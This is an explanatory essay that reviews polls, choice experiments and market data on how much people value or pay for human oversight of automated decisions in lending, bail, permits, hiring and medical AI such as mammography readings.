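# What people will actually pay for human oversight of automated decisions

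## What it means to pay for human oversight, and how it is measured

Human oversight of an automated decision means that a person makes the decision, or can check and change the one a computer system makes. Banks, hospitals, tax-software companies and public agencies provide it, and it takes staff time that software alone would save. Willingness to pay for oversight is the most a person would give up to get it, in money or in something else of value, such as accuracy or time.

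Surveys show public support for human oversight. Fischer and Petersen (2018), in *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen weiß und denkt*, found that 73% of Germans favoured a ban on decisions that algorithms make alone, though only 10% wanted to ban algorithms altogether. In an EU-wide survey from the same year, 64% of respondents preferred humans to make decisions about them, even if algorithms might be objective. Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022), in *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms*, cite both polls as a sign that people may accept the quality of an algorithm's decisions and still reject them. Some of this opinion is weakly held. Almost half of the Germans in the 2018 survey could not say what the word "algorithm" brought to mind. Four years later, Overdiek and Petersen (2022), in *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz weiß und denkt*, found that acceptance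 of automated facial recognition in public places had risen from 36% to 51%.

American polls from 2026 still closely resemble the older European ones. The broadest is Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, an online survey of 5,154 adults (weighted to match the population, though not a random sample). Fewer than one in ten would let AI make unsupervised final decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, although 72% had used at least one major AI tool. In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*, 65% said they definitely would not let AI fly their passenger plane without human review, and 55% said the same about deciding whether they get a job.

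None of these respondents had to give anything up for human oversight. Someone who wanted a person to approve loans, for example, did not have to accept a higher interest rate or wait three weeks longer for a decision. The answers are stated preferences, meaning preferences that people give in reply to a hypothetical question. They show whether people favor human oversight, but not how much they would pay for it. Most of the 73% who support a human check might pay a great deal for it, or almost nothing.

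### A human who decides, reviews or answers afterwards

People who ask for "a human in the loop" may mean different services. They may want a human to make the decision, perhaps with advice from software, or to review the system's decision before it takes effect. Or they may only want to be able to reach a human afterwards to complain or appeal.

Some forms of human oversight cost far more than others because they take more staff time. A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications a month. If staff spend half an hour deciding each one, the work takes 500 hours. If software decides and staff spend three minutes checking each result, it takes 50 hours. If staff review only the decisions that applicants object to, and 5% of applicants object, it takes 25 hours at half an hour per case.

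A three-minute review may be only nominal oversight, in which a human is formally present but rarely changes a wrong decision. Meaningful oversight needs someone with the time, information, skill and authority to find and correct errors. An applicant usually can't tell which kind the lender provides, so review is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer can't judge even after buying it.

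Many poll questions don't distinguish between a human making a decision and a human reviewing one made by AI. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) made this distinction in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, which asked 3,488 US adults whether they wanted AI alone, AI with a final human review, or no AI for each of eight healthcare tasks. For translating for a patient, 52% wanted AI with review, 26% were content with AI alone and 12% wanted no AI. For decisions on insurance claims, only 5% accepted AI alone, and 46% wanted no AI. Human review would not satisfy that 46%, who want a human to make the decision. The Rutgers figures are similar. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% of respondents ruled out any use of AI, while 34% would let it assist with hiring and 26% with parole.

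German evidence points the other way. Researchers at the University of Mannheim found that people rated decisions by a human and an algorithm together about as fair as decisions by humans alone, and inferred that people object to algorithms without human control rather than to algorithms as such. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, since someone can rate a mixed procedure as fair and still tell a pollster that they would prefer not to allow algorithms. Fischer and Petersen found that a large share of the Germans they surveyed supported a right to a second opinion after a decision has been made.

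### Why people want a human, and what they give up

The obvious reason to want human oversight is that a person might catch a mistake. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close to isolating this motive. Pollsters asked 1,397 US adults to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even so, 81% wanted to rely on both, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. The question didn't specify whether AI and a human together would be more accurate than AI alone, so a patient who cared only about a correct reading could sensibly choose both, particularly when the second reader is free. For that reason, a computer scientist at the university seems too quick in taking the 81% as a sign of distrust in AI. Only the 14% who chose a human alone clearly gave up accuracy, and they did so in a hypothetical choice.

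People may have other reasons to pay for a human even if the software performs its task, as defined, perfectly. They may want attention to their own case. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, cite earlier work on patients who resisted medical AI because they thought it would miss what was unique about them. In experiments by Jauernig and colleagues, participants valued a human's freedom to set a rule aside, but not the presence of a human as such. Others may want a person to hold responsible, and someone who signs the decision could fill that role without ever reading the file. Dignity may also matter. A prisoner, for example, may find it degrading for a machine to decide on parole, whatever the outcome. Some people also like company, but a taxi passenger who pays for a human driver because they enjoy the conversation is not really paying for oversight.

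Customers' motives help predict who will keep paying for human review. A customer who pays for accuracy should stop once review no longer reduces errors. One who wants somebody to hold responsible might accept a guarantee from the company instead. A customer who believes that people should be judged by other people would still want human review in both cases.

Paying for human oversight can mean giving up money, accuracy, time or effort. Money is the easiest of these to count. People give up accuracy when they choose a human who makes more mistakes than the software, and time when they wait for a doctor or an agent to become free. People who supervise a system themselves spend time and effort checking it. The people who want oversight may not be the ones who give something up for it. For example, if voters insist on a slower, human parole board, prisoners wait longer for decisions.

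Measured in money, the human premium is how much more people pay for a service with a human in it than for the same service without one. It can be negative. For example, a passenger who dislikes small talk might pay more for a driverless car.

### From poll answers to prices

A poll shows what share of people hold a view. To find out how much people value human oversight, researchers have to make them choose between it and something else they want.

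The discrete choice experiment does this on paper. It is a survey in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, often including price. A respondent might compare a tax service that costs $90, includes human review and takes two days with one that costs $40, has no human and finishes at once, and then face another pair with the features reshuffled. From many such choices the researcher estimates how much each feature adds to the appeal of an option. In the simplest model, human review adds a fixed amount, the human coefficient, and each extra dollar of price adds the cost coefficient, which is normally negative. Willingness to pay is the price increase that exactly cancels the appeal of the human:

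willingness to pay = −(human coefficient ÷ cost coefficient)

Suppose the human coefficient is 0.6 and the cost coefficient is −0.01 per dollar. Willingness to pay is then −(0.6 ÷ −0.01), or $60. An extra $60 lowers the option's appeal by 60 × 0.01 = 0.6, which equals the appeal that having a human adds.

In the standard version of the model (the logit), a coefficient of 0.6 implies that when two options cost the same and are otherwise identical, about 65% of choices go to the one with the human and 35% to the one without. If the option with the human costs $60 more, choices split evenly. An average near $60 could come from a population in which half would pay $120 and the rest nothing. More elaborate models also estimate how much willingness to pay varies between people.

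If price isn't one of the features, the calculation has no cost coefficient to divide by. A human coefficient of 0.6 can't be read as a dollar amount, because the size of all the coefficients depends partly on how erratic people's answers are. The researcher can use only the ratios between coefficients, to rank the features or trade one against another. Such studies often go by the broader name of conjoint experiments.

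*Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) sets out a plan for a study of this kind, which aims for about 2,200 UK adults. Each would choose six times between two fictional tools for screening children whom a teacher, police officer or member of the public has reported to social services. The tools differ in how open and understandable they are, how many errors they prevent, and whether the software only makes a recommendation or makes a preliminary decision that stands unless the social worker overrides it. Respondents would be told that social workers without a tool wrongly close the cases of 10 at-risk children in every 100 referred, and wrongly pursue the cases of 10 safe ones. Dividing the coefficient for a safeguard by the coefficient for one fewer missed child gives the number of additional missed children that respondents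 would tolerate to have the safeguard. The plan calls this willingness to "pay", and the quotation marks are appropriate because the harm would fall on the children.

Even a ranking of features depends on the range over which each one varies. People may well value human review more than a one-point gain in accuracy but less than a twenty-point gain. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suspects that an earlier medical study understated the importance of accuracy because it described accuracy only in phrases such as "somewhat better". For conjoint studies, political scientists usually report the average change in the probability that people pick an option when one feature changes. This statistic combines how many people want a feature with how strongly they want it, so a small minority who would never accept a tool without human review could outweigh a majority with a mild preference for speed.

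All of these surveys are open to hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Bogiatzis-Gibbons acknowledges this problem in the social-care study and adds that hardly anyone will ever buy such a system, so there are no real purchases to compare with the survey answers.

Experiments with real stakes measure revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices with real consequences rather than answers to hypothetical questions. In experiments by Jauernig and colleagues, participants earned money in pairs and could pay ten euro cents to choose whether a human or a computer would apply the rule for dividing it. Expressing no preference was free. The researchers worried that people answering hypothetical questions might pick the human because they think others expect it, and even a small fee discourages that. But a fixed fee gives only a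 lower bound on what people would pay, since someone who paid ten cents might have been willing to pay two euros.

Experimenters can find the most someone would pay by using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, in which participants do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Suppose human review is worth $8 to a participant. She writes down a bid, and a computer then draws a random price between $0 and $20. If the price is at or below her bid, she gets the review and pays the drawn price. Otherwise, she gets no review and pays nothing.

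If she bids $12 and the draw is $10, she must pay $10 for something worth $8 to her. If she bids $5 and the draw is $6, she misses a purchase that would have left her $2 better off. Bidding $8 avoids both mistakes. Her bid determines only whether she buys, and the draw sets the price, so unlike when haggling with a seller, she gains nothing by bidding below her true value. This works only if participants understand the rule, and some will not. To detect a negative premium, the experimenter must also let people bid to remove the human.

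Market prices come from real purchases, usually with higher stakes than a laboratory can offer, but they rarely show what buyers would pay for the human alone. For example, a software company might sell a $20 plan and a $50 plan that adds a human support agent, faster processing and more storage. A customer who knowingly takes the $50 plan values the additions together at $30 or more. She may have wanted only the storage, or she may have been willing to pay $100 for the agent alone, and the sale would look the same. Customers who stay on the $20 plan value the additions at less than $30, but not necessarily at nothing. A better estimate would need two versions of a product that differ only in whether they include a human, and sellers seldom have a reason to offer both.

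### Algorithm aversion

Much of the experimental work on these choices grew out of the idea of algorithm aversion. In 2015 the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues used this term when they reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even when it forecast better than a human. The term now covers any preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. When the algorithm performs better, a person who chooses the human gives up accuracy.

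Contrary results followed within a few years. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, which they called algorithm appreciation. Schaap and colleagues ran three experiments with 841 participants, on financial and romantic decisions, and found little sign that people were averse to algorithms by default. Participants weighed control over the decision against the algorithm's benefits, and did so differently in the two settings. Schaap and colleagues also cite other researchers' finding that a stated preference for human advice did not predict whether people went on to use it.

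They also criticise some of the earlier experiments because participants learned little about the algorithm's accuracy, or less about it than about the human's. Someone who picks the human under those conditions may just be guessing that the human performs better, and that guess can change once they see the error rates.

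## Loans, bail, permits and shared earnings: choosing who decides

In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) showed people error rates before asking them to choose. About 9,000 US adults each compared ten pairs of decision-makers in one of two settings. In one, judges or algorithms decided whether a defendant stayed in jail until trial. In the other, bank managers or algorithms decided whether to approve loans. For each decision-maker, respondents saw how often the defendants it released committed crimes or its borrowers defaulted, and how often it wrongly jailed or refused low-risk people, with separate figures for white people and minorities.

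About a third of the respondents always chose between a human and an algorithm. The researchers drew the figures for both at random from the same range, so neither performed better on average. Respondents chose the human in 53.8% of these comparisons for bail and about 52% for loans.

Bansak and Paulson calculated how much more accurate the algorithm would have to be to get as much support as the human. For bail, their answer is a crime rate 8 percentage points lower. That figure looks about twice as large as it should be. Respondents chose between the two, so each point of support the algorithm gains is one the human loses, and the algorithm has to gain only 3.8 points, half of the 7.6-point gap. In their regression on all respondents, each point off the crime rate adds 1.1 points of support, so the crime rate would have to be about 3.5 points lower (3.8 ÷ 1.1). The same calculation for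 loans gives a default rate half a point lower. Even 3.5 points is a lot of crime to accept in order to have a human judge, though most of the respondents would never be among the victims.

Respondents gave up fairness more easily. Bansak and Paulson measured it as the gap between the rates at which a decision-maker wrongly jailed white and minority defendants. Closing a 20-point gap won about as much support as cutting both rates by 3 points. An algorithm would therefore need a gap roughly 20 points narrower than the judge's to match the judge's support on fairness alone, though by Bansak and Paulson's own arithmetic, no improvement in fairness would be enough. Yet when the researchers asked directly about priorities, 26% of the bail respondents put equal rates first and only 20% put low rates first. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United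 States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that when people compared two algorithms, support for the one with more equal effects across groups fell sharply as its accuracy fell further behind. Support for human oversight in polls may be just as sensitive to what people would have to give up for it.

Some of the remaining preference for humans may reflect guesses about accuracy. About 40% of the bail respondents believed that real judges are both fairer than algorithms and better at keeping crime down, and they picked the human 63% of the time. A third believed algorithms were better on both counts, and they picked the algorithm 56% of the time. The figures on the screen should have made these beliefs irrelevant. Perhaps respondents didn't fully trust the figures, or perhaps people who like human judges for other reasons also credit them with better results. The experiment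 can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What people do when the algorithm is cheaper

Bansak and Paulson's respondents mostly judged decisions about other people. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* draws on a survey in which the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch asked about 4,000 people to imagine a decision about themselves. The decision concerned a coffee-shop gift card worth $10 to $20, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine of several hundred dollars. Each respondent started with either a human or an algorithm, read about the cost, speed and accuracy of both, and could then switch.

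Overall, 52% chose the algorithm. When it offered a better price or a larger benefit, 61% did, against 43% when the human matched it. So something like 18% of respondents would have the human at the same price but give it up for the saving on offer, and 39% kept the human even then. That 39% is not a clean measure of a human premium, because some of them had a faster or more accurate human, and some simply stayed where they started. (Inertia was strong. Of the people who started with an algorithm, 62% kept it, and 58% of those who started with a human did the same.)

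The effect of accuracy information supports the suspicion about guessing. With no information about accuracy, 65% of respondents chose the human. When the human and the automated system were equally accurate, the choices split almost evenly.

Bambauer and Risch also report that people want a human more as the stakes rise, since 56% chose one for the traffic fine and 44% for the gift card. But 58% chose the algorithm for the bank loan, which probably matters more to most people than a fine. People may also have preferred a human for the fine because it is a punishment and they hoped to talk someone out of it.

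Permits are more routine, and people choosing between permit systems give human involvement little weight compared with cost and accuracy. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports how 2,143 UK residents chose, in December 2019, between partly automated systems for issuing work visas and residents' parking permits. For parking, half of the respondents read that officials had little discretion because permits depended on where people lived, while the other half read that officials had a lot because permits depended on need and caring responsibilities. The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance that respondents chose a system.

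| Change in the system | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £1,000 | −20 | not offered | not offered |
| Appeal no longer possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Human share of the decision rises from none to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
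| Human share rises from none to 50% | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Human share rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Only one effect of human involvement is clearly more than chance, a 4-point gain in support when humans have a 75% share in visa decisions. This is about the same gain as from 5 extra points of accuracy. Raising the cost from £10 to £100 per application lowered support by 8 points, so the 4-point gain is worth roughly £45 per application if support falls evenly over that range. The example screen for visas described this as a cost to the government, so respondents would at most have paid it through their taxes. The same calculation for parking permits with little discretion gives about £15, but from a much less certain estimate.

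These figures probably understate what people would pay for having any human involved. Even in the most automated version, where the algorithm made 100% of the decision, respondents read that "an administrator processes the application", so some may have assumed a person was already checking. Respondents also cared two to four times as much about being able to appeal a visa or low-discretion parking decision as about giving humans most of the decision. Having an official hear the few appeals usually costs much less than having one work through every file.

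Horvath and colleagues found one sign that people would accept a higher price for human involvement. For parking permits with little discretion, raising the cost to £100 reduced support by 7 points less when humans made 75% of the decision. But they tested dozens of such combinations, and this result did not recur for the other permits.

A more recent experiment, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), found that users of AI assistants would hypothetically pay $11.20 a month to stop humans from reviewing their conversations, nearly four times the $2.97 they would pay to keep the conversations out of training data. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review. These reviewers make no decisions about the user, so the figures are weak evidence about loans or bail. Still, a human who reviews a loan also reads the applicant's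 bank statements, and some applicants might prefer that nobody did. Bambauer and Risch found that private information had no overall effect on the choice of decider, but they suspect that it pushes different people in opposite directions.

### Choosing a decider and liking its decisions

Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, found that people with real money at stake clearly preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker. The 212 participants, nearly all students, took part online. Most earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. The researchers then paired them up and asked whether an algorithm or an uninvolved person instructed to be fair should redistribute the pair's tokens. If the pair disagreed, chance decided. Participants picked the algorithm in 63% to 64% of 1,152 choices. Choosing was free, so the study shows which option they preferred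 but not how much they would pay for it.

To test whether participants might have wanted to avoid a prejudiced human, Chugunova and Luhan let some of the human deciders see which of two paintings each participant preferred. Sharing even a trivial preference like this can be enough to make people favour their own group. The participants knew the deciders had this information, but it made almost no difference to their choice of decider.

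The algorithm may have appealed to them because it imitated human decisions. The researchers had asked 506 other people how they would divide such earnings, and the algorithm chose at random in proportion to their answers. If 76% of those people would have left a set of tokens alone, the algorithm had a 76% chance of doing the same. Participants knew that it followed patterns in the answers of several hundred people, so those who voted for it may well have been choosing the judgment of that group over that of one stranger.

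Afterwards participants saw each decision, learned who had made it and rated it on seven-point scales. They rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher for both fairness and their own satisfaction, after adjustment for the money they had gained or lost. These differences come from comparing each participant's own ratings with one another. The result is fragile, because when Chugunova and Luhan pooled everyone's ratings instead, the difference in fairness shrank to a size that chance could explain.

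Inconsistent decisions annoyed people much more. The algorithm drew its decision separately for each task, so it could split the earnings from hard work equally yet let the winner of a coin toss keep everything. In 13% of cases its decisions fitted no consistent principle of fairness, compared with 3% for the humans. Participants rated these decisions about 1.4 points less fair, whether a human or the algorithm made them.

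People choose a decider based on the results they expect but rate it on the results they get, which is enough to explain why their choices and ratings can differ. Participants made all six choices before seeing any results, so they could not learn that the algorithm was less consistent. Getting the decider they had asked for did not raise their ratings. If they had chosen again after seeing the results, some might have switched, and the 63% might not have lasted.

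People may also tolerate or resent an automated decider in ways that their choices and ratings don't show. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) placed 382 workers under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, without harming the workers' motivation or sense of fairness. The researchers attribute this to a weaker emotional reaction to AI evaluation. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) studied 1,491 volunteers who wrote fundraising messages for a non-profit that works on food insecurity. Those with little commitment to the cause put in 11% to 14% less effort when AI evaluated them. A charity in that position might find a human evaluator worth paying for, even if no volunteer asked for one.

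### Whether people value a human decision for its own sake

An experiment can show that people value a human decision for its own sake only if they have no other reason to want one. The permit experiment can't show this, because respondents saw the algorithm's accuracy but not the administrator's. Bansak and Paulson's contests and Bambauer and Risch's equal-accuracy comparisons come closer. The first show a small preference for the human, and the second show roughly none.

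A study of job seekers provides much better evidence in favour. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States eight times which of two hiring systems they would rather face. The AI decided alone in some systems, while in others a human decided, either with suggestions from the AI or after it had screened out some applicants. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the researchers varied this rate independently of who decided.

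Having a human decide raised the chance that job seekers picked a system by 27 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by almost the same amount. The right to human review after a rejection, which European law already grants for some automated decisions, added 16 points. An independent bias audit added 7.

Job seekers do not seem to have wanted a human mainly to correct mistakes, since they did not value one more when mistakes were more common. The human added 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and 23.9 points when it wrongly rejected 30%. The value of an appeal hardly changed between the two error rates. A human who decides only after AI screening still added 26 points, even though that person never sees the applicants the AI rejected and so cannot correct those mistakes.

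Wang and colleagues are cautious about this result because job seekers may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. Involving a human also cost nothing, and it didn't delay the answer or reduce the chance of an interview.

These job seekers may have valued a human so much more than the other respondents did because the human in the hiring experiment worked with the AI instead of replacing it. Many people seem to want both, as in the Quinnipiac question about medical scans. The job seekers' personal stake seems a weaker explanation, because Bambauer and Risch's respondents were also judging a system they would face themselves, and they split evenly when accuracy was equal.

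For the job seekers, choosing a human to make the final decision meant getting both a person's presence and that person's freedom to decide differently. Jauernig and colleagues separated the two in experiments on dividing earnings, where choosing a decider cost ten cents. Their algorithm applied a rule chosen by other participants exactly and impartially, so nobody had reason to doubt its quality. Even so, 55% of 60 participants paid for a human who could replace the rule after seeing what each worker had earned, while 18% paid for the algorithm and 27% kept their ten cents.

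In a second experiment with 58 other participants, the human would lose a €10 fee for departing from the rule. This time 67% paid for neither, 19% paid for the algorithm and 14% paid for the human. The sample was small and everyone was in a university laboratory, so the experiment could have missed a weak preference for having a human present. But the share paying for the human had been 55% in the first experiment, and a drop that large is very unlikely to be chance. It suggests that most of the people who paid for a human in the first experiment wanted somebody who could make an exception.

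Jauernig and colleagues suspect that weaker workers were hoping for mercy. In the task that earned the money, workers who ended up with a human free to change the rule completed about 19 items on average, compared with 28 for those under the algorithm. But they may also have worked less hard because they expected leniency. Any who hoped for mercy had little chance of it, because only 4 of the 20 humans who were free to change the rule did so, and all four went back to the rule they had originally proposed, before they knew anything about the workers.

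## Patients: stated prices for a doctor, real payments for an AI reading

The job seekers who strongly preferred a human to make the decision did not have to pay for one. Researchers have run similar experiments with patients in which the choice had a price, and the amounts range from about $3 to about $158.

The highest stated prices come from Hong Kong. In *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations*, Yim, Chung and colleagues asked 713 adults to choose between imaginary consultations that differed in who conducted them, waiting time, appointment length, diagnostic accuracy, follow-up and price. Respondents valued a consultation with AI alone at $66.90 to $157.90 less than one with a human clinician, depending on the medical specialty. A consultation that combined the two fell in between. In the standard model, the coefficients behind these prices (−0.56 to −0.82) mean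 that respondents would choose the human roughly 64% to 69% of the time if the options were otherwise identical, including in price. The equivalent share for bail and loans was only 52% to 54%.

Yim and colleagues report that aversion to AI was stronger where the medical risk was higher, but this explains only part of the spread in prices. The strongest aversion was about 1.5 times the weakest, while the highest price was 2.4 times the lowest. Willingness to pay is the human coefficient divided by the cost coefficient, so respondents must also have minded cost less in some specialties than in others.

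Ignorance of AI doesn't seem to explain the aversion. Yim and colleagues sorted respondents into those who were pragmatic, those who cared mostly about performance and those who were averse to AI. The averse group scored highest on AI literacy.

In *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment*, Lewandowska, Street and colleagues surveyed 533 members of the public in Australia about AI for planning cancer treatment. Respondents would pay about $79 more out of pocket for a system that assists a clinician than for one that works autonomously. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) list this price in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of 27 studies that used discrete choice experiments. The review also includes a study of 203 Chinese tuberculosis patients, who would pay about $3.25 to have AI and a physician manage their disease together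 instead of AI alone.

These prices aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that people in Hong Kong value a doctor twenty to fifty times as much as Chinese tuberculosis patients do. The Hong Kong prices are for having a human alone instead of AI alone, while the other two are for adding a human to an AI. The Hong Kong respondents liked the combination less than a human alone, so they would pay less than those prices to add a human to an AI. A consultation, a course of cancer treatment and routine supervision of tuberculosis also differ in cost and risk.

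The tuberculosis patients also cared more about cost than about anything else in their experiment. When people are that sensitive to cost, even a strong preference for a physician translates into only a few dollars. Respondents probably also take the prices they are shown as a hint about what is reasonable. The amounts also depend on whose money respondents are spending. Zhang and colleagues' list includes 109 Dutch trauma surgeons who valued adding patients' own reports of their health to a decision-support app at about $29,000 a year, presumably from a hospital budget.

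Rankings within a single study avoid most of these problems. In the tuberculosis study, the $3.25 for a physician was the highest price for any feature, more than ten times the lowest. Clinician oversight was also worth the most in the Australian study, where the lowest price was $2, for a feature about the use of personal data. But the tuberculosis study had no feature for how well the AI worked, according to Zhang and colleagues' classification. Patients may have wanted the physician because they guessed that the AI alone would make more mistakes. The Hong Kong and Australian respondents saw accuracy listed separately, so their prices come closer to what a human is worth when accuracy stays the same.

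Interviews about online medical consultations in China are consistent with the prices. In *Using Theory-Based Frameworks to Identify Barriers, Facilitators, Expectations, and Willingness to Pay*, many participants thought a fully automated service should be free or cheap, and found a fee more acceptable if health professionals reviewed the advice.

### How a doctor compares with better software

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, compared a clinician with other ways of making medical AI safer. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At the clinic, a booth photographs the rash and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Each respondent chose six times between two such visits, knowing that all visits cost the same. The table shows how much each feature raised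 the chance that respondents picked a visit.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
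| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No such certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most. This is true if the alternative is an AI that does worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would knowingly use. If the software already matches a general practitioner, replacing it with software better than a specialist adds 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), while having a clinician present adds 18.4. So a clinic with software that good would attract more of these respondents by keeping a clinician than by upgrading the software, as long as it charged them nothing extra.

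It isn't clear what respondents expected the clinician to do, because the description specified only whether one was present during the visit. Bracic and colleagues use this as a proxy for oversight of the AI, but a clinician can also answer questions, prescribe a cream or calm someone down. Respondents also weren't told how good the clinician was at diagnosing rashes. If the AI is better than a specialist, a general practitioner who overrules it may well make the diagnosis worse.

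Official approval might win over as many patients as a clinician does, for less money. The effects of FDA approval and local certification add up to 18.9 points, about the same as the effect of a clinician, though the experiment did not test whether the effects add up when both approvals are present. A developer gets FDA approval once for many patients, while the clinic has to pay for a clinician's time at every visit. Bracic and colleagues also point out that a strong preference for a clinician limits how far AI can extend care to places that are short of doctors.

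In the wider literature, performance also tends to matter most to people. Zhang and colleagues found that effectiveness, which covers features such as accuracy, ranked first in 17 of the 30 medical settings they compared. That count understates the pattern, because effectiveness couldn't rank first in the six of the 27 studies that didn't include it. *AI and breast screening* (Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian experiment in which over 2,000 women chose between mammograms read by two radiologists, by AI and a radiologist, or by AI alone. Effectiveness mattered more to them than who read the scan.

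Some of this reflects the ranges researchers chose. In one Chinese study, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, while the time to a diagnosis ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes. A Danish and a Singaporean study of the general public were exceptions. In both, responsibility ranked above effectiveness, which fits the idea that some people want a human mainly so that someone can be held to account.

All 27 studies used hypothetical choices, and none of them checked the answers against what people did later.

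Patients seem to give performance much less weight when researchers ask them directly than when they offer trade-offs. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, 66.1% of 1,534 breast clinic patients said they would prefer a radiologist even if AI proved more accurate. The choice experiments suggest that many of them would choose AI if the gap in accuracy were large enough. The survey's summary doesn't specify a gap, and a patient who imagines a tiny one gives up very little accuracy by insisting on a radiologist.

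Patients also say they would give up time. According to The ASCO Post's *Most Patients Support Use of AI in Mammogram Readings, Survey Reveals*, almost 60% of respondents at an academic hospital and a clinic network for poorer patients would rather wait longer for a radiologist than rely on an immediate AI reading. Only 6.6% would accept AI as the sole reader. If AI found something abnormal, 84% wanted a radiologist to review the mammogram, but only 44% wanted AI to review scans that radiologists had flagged.

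### An AI reading for $40

The check that American women can actually buy is the less popular of the two. In 2023, RadNet, a Los Angeles company with more than 400 imaging centres, began selling an AI reading of screening mammograms, using software from its subsidiary DeepHealth. The AI reading is added to the radiologist's, and if the software flags a suspected cancer that the radiologist does not, another radiologist may review the mammogram.

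Bryan Haslam and colleagues at DeepHealth reported the first results in *Patient Self-Pay for AI-Driven Enhanced Review Program in Screening Mammography*. Ten practices offered the service to 747,604 women over 12 months. Overall, 23% bought it, and in the final month 33% did. The share then grew to 36%, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (RSNA, 2024), and to about 40%, according to Radiology Business' *Rayus Radiology joins others in offering $40 mammography AI add-on service*. On an earnings call in November, RadNet (2025) put it above 45%. Some of the newest users may not be paying for themselves, because RadNet also said on the call that several medical groups that receive a fixed sum per patient had agreed to cover the service.

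These women spent their own money, so their choices are better evidence than any of the surveys. But RadNet charged a fixed fee, first $60 and later $40, so the purchases give only a lower bound on what the buyers would have paid. Take-up was 40%, so most women turned the service down. Some of them may have wanted it but couldn't afford it, or may not have had the offer properly explained. The lower price may not account for the growth in enrolment, because women and clinic staff were also getting used to the service.

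RadNet's income suggests that fewer women pay than these shares imply. The company performs over 2 million mammograms a year, according to a speaker at RadNet's *2025 Investor Day* (2025), or about 500,000 a quarter. If 40% of them included a $40 AI reading, the service would bring in $8 million a quarter. The service earned roughly $4 million in the first quarter of 2025, up from $3 million a year earlier. Both figures could be right, since some mammograms are not screening exams and some centres may not have offered the service. The 40% would then be a share of the women offered the service, not of all RadNet's patients.

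A survey experiment from April 2026 shows more clearly how demand changes with price. Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 2,534 women over 40 whether they would pay for an additional AI reading at a randomly assigned price. AuntMinnie's *Accuracy, ads influence women's willingness to pay for AI mammography* reports that 24.4% said they would at $50, 17.1% at $200, and 13.4% at $500.

Demand fell by less than half when the price rose from $50 to $500, which is surprisingly little. If women behaved this way in clinics, a seller would take in about $12 for each woman offered the $50 price and $67 for each woman offered the $500 price, and it would have been a mistake for RadNet to cut its price to $40. Perhaps RadNet has other reasons to keep the price low, such as winning over insurers, but I suspect many women who said yes to $500 would not have paid it.

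The answers at $50 look more realistic, since the 24.4% is close to the 23% who bought RadNet's service over its first reported year, and below the later shares. Take-up in a clinic could well be higher than in a survey, because the offer reaches a woman when cancer is already on her mind and comes from a business that wants to sell it.

What women read about the AI mattered at least as much as the price. The share who would pay was 26.5% after seeing an advertisement, 25.3% after seeing good accuracy rates, 14.2% after seeing good error rates, and 7% after seeing poor error rates. Accuracy and error rates describe the same kind of performance, so some of these women must have been overrating or underrating the AI.

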